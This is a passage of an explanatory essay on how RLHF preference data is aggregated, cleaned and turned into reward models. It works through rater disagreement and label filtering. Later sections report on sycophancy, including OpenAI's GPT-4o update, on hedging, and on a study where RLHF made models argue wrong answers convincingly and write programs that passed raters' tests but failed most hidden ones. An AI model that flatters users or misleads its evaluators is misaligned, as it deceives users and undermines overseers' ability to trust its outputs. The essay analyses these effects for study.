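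A third answer to the career question illustrates the effect. Answer A offers five small changes at work, Answer B offers five ways to prepare to leave, and Answer C urges the person to resign today. Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, while B always beats C. Now suppose screening reduces the second group to 10% of raters.

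| Answer | Average win rate with a 60/40 split | Average win rate with a 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| A (small changes) | (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6 | (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.9 |
| B (prepare to leave) | (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7 | (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55 |
| C (resign today) | (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2 | (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05 |

Before screening, B scores highest although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures puts B about 0.31 above A, so the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No set of three scores can reproduce all three splits, so training finds the closest fit.

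After screening, A scores highest. A less severe test could also produce this change, because A overtakes B as soon as the second group falls below a third of the raters. The invented entrance test with a 75% cutoff reduced its dissenting group from 40% to about 6%.

Many people would call B's win in the unscreened group a fair compromise, because B is nobody's last choice, whereas A is the last choice of 40%. It is more worrying that B's win depends on C. Without C, A would have beaten B by 0.6 to 0.4, so the same raters with the same opinions can produce opposite rankings of A and B depending on what else they were shown. In real datasets, raters also compare some pairs much more often than others, which gives those pairs more influence than the theorem assumes.

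Borda count can also reward raters for lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, the win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A would come first. A contractor who sees one pair at a time is unlikely to try this. The risk would be greater if a developer gave organised groups of raters real authority over a model, as in Coyne's third role.

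### How strongly people care

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises pupils on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which makes things slightly better for the majority and much worse for the pupils who need the money.

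In an invented example, 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the poorer pupils, gain 10. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, and its score is 1.39 below that of the alternative. If the poorer pupils gained only 2 points, the average effect would be −0.4, but every vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

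They also tested the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true values. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The average value keeps rising past 0.8, but the average win rate drops from about 0.90 to 0.45 because these options are worth zero half the time. The learned scores followed the win rate closely, so options that some people would love and others would hate scored below options that everyone found fairly good.

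Preference learning ranks answers by average benefit when the hidden variation has the same distribution for every answer, for example when raters make random errors that are equally large for every answer. The ranking can go wrong when one answer matters enormously to a few people.

Numerical ratings would record some of this intensity, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on true benefits would recover their average. But people's ratings are a poor measure of benefit, as the erratic scores in PRISM suggest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting each person's choice equally at least prevents raters from gaining influence by exaggerating.

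### What raters disagree about

The examples so far assume that raters disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked how often this is true of real preference data. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously been published only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, who could call either answer slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between a pair's ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

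A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone's preference was slight or absent. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The disagreement was strong, with at least one rater significantly preferring each answer, in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it would have seen much less of it.

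The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and identified ten causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
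| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer is wrong, or how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

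Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. Their samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on which causes applied (a kappa of about 0.6). But Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, where they examined pairs from Anthropic's data on which their annotators disagreed. They attributed 28% of the disagreement to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, such as how weak a tip has to be before it counts against an answer.

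Most of these disputes are much less dramatic than the religious or political ones people usually associate with conflicting values. Two people who disagree about whether an answer about gift jewellery should be 53 words or 356 may have the same moral views. Many users would be happy if the model asked how much detail they wanted. A single score can't represent that solution, because it has to favour either the long answer or the short one for everyone.

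### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on 500 new pairs. The models favoured one answer about as decisively on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. If the models had reflected the disagreement, the score gaps would have been small on the pairs where raters disagreed.

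The researchers also tested whether the size of the score gap could identify pairs with strong disagreement. They used AUC, as in the Sparrow experiment, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. All four scores were below 0.5, so a small gap did not indicate disagreement.

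Combining the raters' answers into one majority label explains only part of the problem. When the researchers trained on every individual judgment from MultiPref, the model became less confident. The average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters had called ties. But it was no better at identifying contested pairs, with an AUC of 0.44. This is compatible with Askell and colleagues' finding that most of their reward models were well calibrated on summaries. A model can be right 70% of the time when it predicts 70%, even if its predictions don't show whether a particular pair divides people or just has a difficult answer.

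AI raters have the same problem. A language model given a widely used judging prompt picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of its high-agreement pairs. When one answer in a diverging pair complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the model favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who replaced human raters with this judge would be adopting a fairly consistent policy on a question people disagree about, possibly without noticing.

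### Cleaning the labels as a second screening

Developers can also remove or change labels after raters have finished. Many researchers think of this as removing noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes inconsistent and noisy feedback together as a problem especially common in subjective tasks. But careful people also disagree most on subjective tasks, so filtering out noise can easily remove real differences of opinion too.

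Yeh and colleagues built a cleaned version of Anthropic's dataset, called HH-Clean, by comparing each human label with the preferences of eight existing reward models. They reversed the label when all eight models scored the other reply higher. In one such case, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other suggestions. The original label ranked a reply that kept talking about board games above one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. In the harmlessness data, they removed pairs where few of the models matched the label, because both replies were often bad. They kept most other disputed pairs to preserve differences of opinion.

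They then trained one model on the cleaned data and another on the original. GPT-4o judged the first model's answers as good or better on 77 of 100 prompts. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often cleaning improved an answer. The first model also predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the second, but they tested each model on its own dataset. If cleaning also removed difficult or unusual judgments from the test data, accuracy would rise even if the model had learned nothing more about people's preferences.

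Cleaning preference data doesn't always help. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most reliable method removed any pair on which more than half of six reward models disagreed with the label, and it raised the trained model's average reward on all four datasets. Keeping those pairs but reversing their labels lowered it on three. On HelpSteer2, 8 of the 13 methods did worse than no cleaning, perhaps partly because the dataset's creators had already removed the pairs with the most disagreement.

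Yeh and Li explain that removing the pairs that reward models flag usually works better than reversing their labels, because many of these pairs have vague prompts or two bad answers, so neither order is right. But they acknowledge that preferences have no ground truth, so they can't count how many good labels a method throws away. They graded the results with GPT-4o and another reward model. If these favor the same kinds of answers as the six models that did the filtering, they could rate the results as better when the filtering had only made the dataset narrower.

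Cleaning can act as a second screening even when every rater stays on the project. Return to the contested items in the invented entrance test, where 56% of careful applicants took the researchers' side. Suppose a committee of reward models takes that side on 80% of these pairs, whatever the human label says, and the developer removes every label the committee rejects. The labels that remain are

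researchers' side: 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.448

other side: 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.088

so the researchers' side now has 84% of the labels. If the entrance test had already raised its support to 76%, cleaning would raise it further, to 93%. Two filters that each look moderate can together make a divided group look almost unanimous.

### Whose judgment the filter applies

A few people can set the standard for a very large dataset. In the largest project of this kind, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and used 26 million of them to train a series of reward models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, checked an initial set. They followed guidelines that a language model had drafted for each pair, and could use search engines and other AI models. If an annotator couldn't decide which answer was better, the team discarded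 the pair.

The researchers trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs to approximate what they call the "true" human preference distribution. They then used this model to help filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. Fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final dataset, had passed full human verification.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs had barely improved on the starting model. The researchers also tested how much the annotators' instructions and tools contributed.

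| Training data | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | |
| Plus pairs checked with only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Plus pairs checked with written attributes and guidelines | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Plus pairs checked under the full protocol, with external tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the full protocol, which required annotators to look up facts and have code run before judging. This fits the earlier distinction between instructions that help raters notice something and instructions that tell them what to prefer. The researchers classified about three-quarters of the pairs as objective, and looking up facts helps raters judge those pairs whatever their values are.

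There is also some evidence that models trained with the filter learned more than the team's own taste. One benchmark contains 16,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different chatbots. The new model predicted 77% of these choices, compared with 64% for the best earlier open model. The visitors had not followed the team's guidelines, so the team's standard evidently matched many other people's preferences too. But average accuracy can rise even when predictions get worse for people with less common tastes.

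Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not capture minority preferences, because annotators had to follow set criteria rather than their own preferences. They defend this choice by reporting that reward models tended to learn superficial cues, such as text format, when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences. They also found that reversing the labels of discarded pairs improved their reward models, the opposite of what Yeh and Li usually found for chatbots. The different measures of success or the more careful filter may explain this. In both projects, though, the filter's errors on clear items are much easier to detect than its effect on contested ones.

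A developer could limit the damage by removing a label when a source or a program shows it to be wrong, and keeping it when the only evidence against it is that other models rank the responses differently. HH-Clean partly does this, but it still relies on reward models to tell mistakes from opinions, and those models were trained on the judgments of earlier raters who had their own instructions and screening.

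### A separate score for each criterion

A developer can have the reward model output more than one number instead of removing disagreement. The simplest version outputs a separate score for each criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured what happens without separate scores, using Anthropic's dataset. A reward model trained on both its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gets no information about which question a rater was answering.

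The researchers trained one reward model on each half and another on the combined data. They tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the model scored one safe reply and one harmful reply. The table also includes models that estimate a range of scores.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
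|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, judged by its average (normal curve) | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Range, judged by its low end (normal curve) | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Range, judged by its average (fixed levels) | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, judged by its low end (fixed levels) | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

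The combined model did worse on each task than the model trained specifically for that task. Keeping two scores would let a developer reject replies with a poor harmlessness score and rank the rest by helpfulness. Safe RLHF's raters judged the two criteria separately, as this method requires. The experiment with the combined model didn't test the method, so it's unclear how much of the lost performance it would recover.

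Scoring several aspects of an answer separately has had mixed results on general benchmarks. ArmoRM, a reward model that does this and then weighs the scores, builds on a single-score model called FsfairX. Liu and colleagues tested both. ArmoRM scored higher on the best-known benchmark (90.4 against 84.7) but lower at predicting Chatbot Arena choices (60.6 against 63.1), and its average across all seven benchmarks was almost the same (67.4 against 67.5). A more recent model, LMUnit, checks answers against written criteria. Its best version scored 82.1 on a harder benchmark, higher than any earlier model that Liu and colleagues list, but their own single-score model reached 84.1 with far fewer parameters. When most items have a right answer, clean data seems to matter more than the number of scores.

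Separate scores for each criterion are more useful than a single score when a developer needs to see or change a trade-off. Even with separate scores, raters can disagree within a criterion. For example, two raters judging helpfulness may want answers of different lengths.

### Scores with a range

Separate scores also require a record of which criterion each rater used. If raters quietly interpret the same instruction in different ways, no such record exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train the reward model to give each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, the distribution is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

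P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over a set of fixed score levels. A wide distribution is meant to show that an answer's value depends on something the model can't see, such as who is judging.

One comparison can't reveal the width of the score distributions. A 70% preference for A fits a gap of 1 between the means with a combined spread of about 1.9, or a gap of 2 with a spread of about 3.8. The model has to infer the widths from how each answer, and others like it, compare with many different answers. Even so, it detected the mixed criteria in Anthropic's data. The visible text explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% when the researchers combined them.

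A developer can also use the distribution cautiously by judging each answer by the low end of its range, here the lowest 1%. As the table shows, doing this with fixed levels reduced the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%, from 25.1% under an ordinary score, but also lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. Estimating the range did not help by itself, since both versions preferred harmful replies more often than the ordinary model did when answers were judged by their average scores.

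This caution is easy to defend when the hidden disagreement is between "useful" and "dangerous", but harder to defend on the career question. Suppose Answer A has a mean score of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, and Answer B a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 1.0. The lowest 1% of scores falls below about 0.5 for A and −1.1 for B, so the cautious rule ranks A higher even though B is better on average. A developer who applied this rule everywhere would favour answers that nobody minds over answers that many people value highly.

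In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on information that developers normally discard, including every rater's answer, ties, and whether a preference was slight or significant. On MultiPref, their model was as accurate as an ordinary one (66.4% against 66.3%) and better at finding contested pairs, with an AUC of 0.62 against 0.46. On HelpSteer2, the best AUC was 0.65, from a model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5. The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues had AUCs of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and was much less accurate at predicting preferences.

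An AUC of 0.62 means that, given one pair that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, the model ranks the agreed pair as more contested 38% of the time. That is good enough to choose which pairs to send to more raters, but not to decide automatically which disagreements are real. A developer that already pays for several raters per pair would only have to keep all of their answers, instead of discarding some, to collect the labels.

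### A separate score for each rater or group

A range can show that people disagree but not who holds which view. For that, the reward model needs the rater's identity or group as an input. One way is to add a personal correction to a shared score:

r(A for rater i) = r(A) + dᵢ(A)

In the example with three answers, separate scores for the two groups would put A first for the 60% and B first for the 40%. Everyone would then get their favourite answer, which no single ranking can achieve.

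There is much less evidence that this works with real raters. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers chose what people disagreed about and how often. Such tests can show that a method recovers a division built into the data, but real divisions may be less clear-cut. Liu and colleagues leave personalised reward models to future work.

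The closest real measurements come from Ali and colleagues, who found fairly small differences between chatbots trained on different groups' ratings. Since people within each group also disagreed widely, a score for "women" or "conservatives" would still average over most of the variation. Scores for individuals avoid that problem but need far more data from each person than PRISM's participants supplied. A developer would also have to know which score to use for a new user, and asking someone whether they like short answers is much less intrusive than inferring their politics. Ghafouri and colleagues warned that if two raters differ only because they read "helpful" differently, personal scores would preserve the misunderstanding.

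Screening limits this remedy more than the others. If the group that prefers B makes up 10% of raters and each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had one rater, only about 3,300 prompts would have a judgment from that group. Candidates who failed the entrance test would contribute no judgments, so no model could learn a score that reflects their preferences.

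## What the trained model inherits

The reward model's scores affect users indirectly, through the reinforcement learning that changes the language model. This training doesn't preserve the strength of raters' preferences, so a weak preference among raters can become something the model does most of the time.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Suppose that when a user states a mistaken belief, raters choose a reply that agrees over one that corrects the user 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is small, at ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, but with a penalty weight β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that initially agreed in 20% of cases would end up agreeing in 65%.

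Collecting more labels reduces random error but not consistent bias. If raters voted at random, the share choosing the agreeing reply in 100 comparisons would typically differ from 50% by about five points, as much as the bias above. In 10,000 comparisons it would differ by about half a point, while a consistent bias would still be five points.

Some random error still remains, because the reward model will misjudge kinds of answers that few raters saw. Optimisation then favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers will be overrated by about 1.25 on average.

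Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the effect of bias. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree, then under ideal training

change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over the corrections, and Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. In the example, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, so the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.4 / 2.3 = 0.45, the rise from 20% to 65%. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user. A model that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 7% of the time after the same training.

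The averages m₁ and m₀ depend heavily on the highest scores. Suppose all corrections score 0, 99% of agreeing replies score −0.1, and the remaining, unusually charming 1% score 1. Agreeing replies score lower on average. With light training (β = 1), a model that started from an even split agrees slightly less often than before, so a developer who tested it at that point would see an improvement. With β = 0.1, it agrees more than 99% of the time, almost always in the charming way.

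Raters can also favour agreement in most pairs without producing a sycophantic model. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average log odds of preferring an agreeing reply to a correcting one determine which type scores higher on average. For example, if 55% of raters prefer agreement in each of nine pairs and 95% prefer the correction in a tenth, the average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10 = −0.11. This favours correction because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones.

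Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful where correction had. This is good evidence that optimisation follows the reward model's bias in either direction. The experiment can't show which raters or instructions caused the bias, because it began with finished reward models.

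### Hedging

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the model sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that this depended on the size and weight of the cannonball, among other things. The researchers suspected that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may therefore have favoured replies that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to favour them too.

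This account is plausible because training enlarges consistent biases, such as a slight preference for the humbler reply on every subject. But the researchers did not test it. A test would have required two groups of raters, one with the instruction and one without, to judge the same answers, and then a model trained on each group's choices. The habit could also have come from the example answers that raters wrote for the model to imitate. The published guide can't show which explanation is right, because it dates from the final evaluation.

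A newer experiment on a different behaviour comes closer to testing whether a judge's instructions reach the model. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used AI raters. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a language model write two sets of grading criteria for each, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. None of the requests for criteria mentioned sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

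The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) under each set of criteria and measured how often each copy agreed with users when it should have challenged them. After 1,000 training steps, the rate averaged 39.9% for models whose judges rewarded the value and 36.9% for those whose judges rewarded its opposite. It was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The difference grew with training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and about 3 at the end.

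Because only the criteria differed within each pair, this is stronger causal evidence than any available on hedging. But the effect is small, and the researchers picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. People might also interpret "supportive" less literally than the AI judge did.

### What raters reward when a user is wrong

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) searched human preference data for the source of sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. A logistic regression using only these features predicted the raters' choices on new pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about as well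 as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favoured truthful replies. A six-point effect would still matter after training, because with β = 0.1, a 56% preference multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by 11.

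The regression shows only an association. GPT-4 assigned the feature labels, and a reply that matches the user's views may differ from its rival in ways the 23 features don't cover. Sharma and colleagues therefore also optimised replies against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. The highest-scoring replies were more truthful when the researchers told the same preference model that the user wanted truthful answers. So the original scores sometimes favoured sycophancy over truth, but human preferences were probably only part of the cause of sycophancy.

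Agreeing with a user is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded whether each user's claim was valid before they compared the replies. They did this for three collections of human judgments: Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which people in five countries compared answers as part of a project on diverse values.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | "More" as a share of untied pairs |
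|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters' preference for agreement was weak in all three datasets and nearly absent in Community Alignment, even with ties excluded. It was often strongest when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable reply won by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 in Anthropic's data, and lost by 2 in Community Alignment.

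*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the pull towards agreement, because a choice between two replies loses most of what the rater values and leaves agreement as a simple cue. That is true of more data of the same kind, but the differences in the table count against the claim that every set of human comparisons must contain a strong bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative raters and deliberately varied samples may help to capture preferences against flattery. The three projects also differed in their prompts, models and the question they asked, so the comparison can't show that recruitment caused the differences. The researchers also didn't train models on the three datasets to see whether the weak preference would grow.

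### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

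Reweighting rewards can have a large effect on the trained model. OpenAI has not published its figures, so suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 above a flattering one, while the votes score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the votes get 10% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22. If they get half, the flattering reply leads by 0.10. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes both equally often, the model trained with the 10% weight writes the honest reply nine times as often as the flattering one, while the model trained with the 50% weight writes the flattering reply 2.7 times as often as the honest one.

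Users who rate replies with a thumbs up or down have passed no screening test and read no rating guide, and they judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this self-rating makes feedback more sycophantic, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer a reply that repeats it, and here the rater is the user. A contractor told to mark down flattery, as Project Lily's reviewers were, at least has a reason to resist a pleasing reply.

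The episode therefore supports the case for instructions, particularly as user testing had failed to catch the problem. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but people can enjoy a flattering reply without wanting an adviser who flatters them. Some of its expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and followed the users' verdict, a decision it later called wrong. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported for Fortune that other users were complaining on social media within days.

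OpenAI's account doesn't prove that unscreened user votes caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no results for a version without the votes. The company also didn't say what the primary signal consisted of, so there is no basis for crediting screened raters with keeping sycophancy down. Even if the votes were responsible, the voters differed from paid raters in recruitment, instructions and personal stake, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of these.

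Some of the behaviour may not have come from training rewards. OpenAI's first emergency fix was to change the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. According to Goldman, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old version, which told the model to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI also said that memory of past chats sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. This increase, which involved no raters, was more than twice the effect of the grading criteria in their training experiment.

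A developer could also correct the score directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. The penalty equals β ln(m₁/m₀). In the opening example this is 0.20, the same as the advantage that raters gave to agreement. The penalty leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, but the developer needs software that can reliably recognise agreement. The researchers did not train a model this way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training against sycophancy might teach a model to avoid it only "when it'll be obvious".

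### Persuasion without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can make a model better at convincing raters that its wrong answers are correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts and compared the verdicts with known solutions, before and after RLHF.

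| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

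The models barely became more accurate, but raters approved of them more often. In the first row, raters' accuracy ended up below chance. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while an incorrect program from the untrained model failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

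*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the original study's code and disputes its apparent direct demonstration that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In the question task, the reward model did not receive the passage, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The language model received only about the first 480 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged around 5,000. The critics estimate that this left out the information needed to answer in 86 to 88% of cases. In their rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

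Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment in the second row of the table, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and added step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers are. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problems cut short, and its result stands for now.

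Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in RL software, and that they had withheld the passage on purpose to imitate raters who have no time to read a long source. Few developers would train a model on questions it can't answer, so the critics are right that the experiment doesn't represent standard practice. But it can show that when neither the model nor the judge can consult the evidence, training can reward only persuasive argument. With the evidence restored, the same kind of training made the model more accurate.

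### Whether better rating can keep up

Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT at OpenAI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind an online forum for AI safety research, argued over how much such improvements matter. Habryka had described RLHF as hiring online workers to think about each task for a few seconds. Hilton replied that most of the practical difficulty is in getting people to reward the right thing at sufficient scale. He estimated that going beyond that caricature in WebGPT's data collection took about a third of the project's effort, or two-thirds counting the citations that the model supplied to help raters check its claims. He was most hopeful about this kind of model assistance, because it can improve as models do.

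Habryka accepted that "minutes" was the right word and that the difference mattered. But he thought the process still consisted of lightly filtered contractors with a manual spending a few minutes on each item, and he doubted that methods which improve feedback on present tasks would keep working on much harder ones. Both expected that raters who know little about the task would not be enough in future, but they disagreed about whether research on better rating changes the underlying problem. Another participant argued that RLHF's rewards can at least withstand more optimisation than earlier hand-written ones, though this left open whether they can withstand enough.

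In an invented example, raters compare a correct, dull reply with a wrong, persuasive one. Those who don't check the replies prefer the wrong one 65% of the time, and those who check prefer it only 5% of the time. If 10% of raters check, raters prefer the wrong reply in 59% of comparisons, and with β = 0.1 a model that started with both equally likely writes it about 38 times as often as the correct one. If 40% check, they prefer the wrong reply in 41% of comparisons, and the model writes the correct one about 38 times as often as the wrong one. The two replies are equally likely when 25% of raters check, so raising the share of careful judgments past that point reverses which reply the model writes more often. This is why the effort Hilton describes can be worthwhile.

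Suppose the model's mistakes become subtler, so that only half of the raters who check find the error and the other half vote like those who don't check. With 40% checking, the wrong reply wins 53% again, and training favours it. The developer would have to get more than 50% of raters to check for the correct reply to win. This example illustrates Habryka's worry that each improvement in rating has to outpace the growing difficulty of the work.

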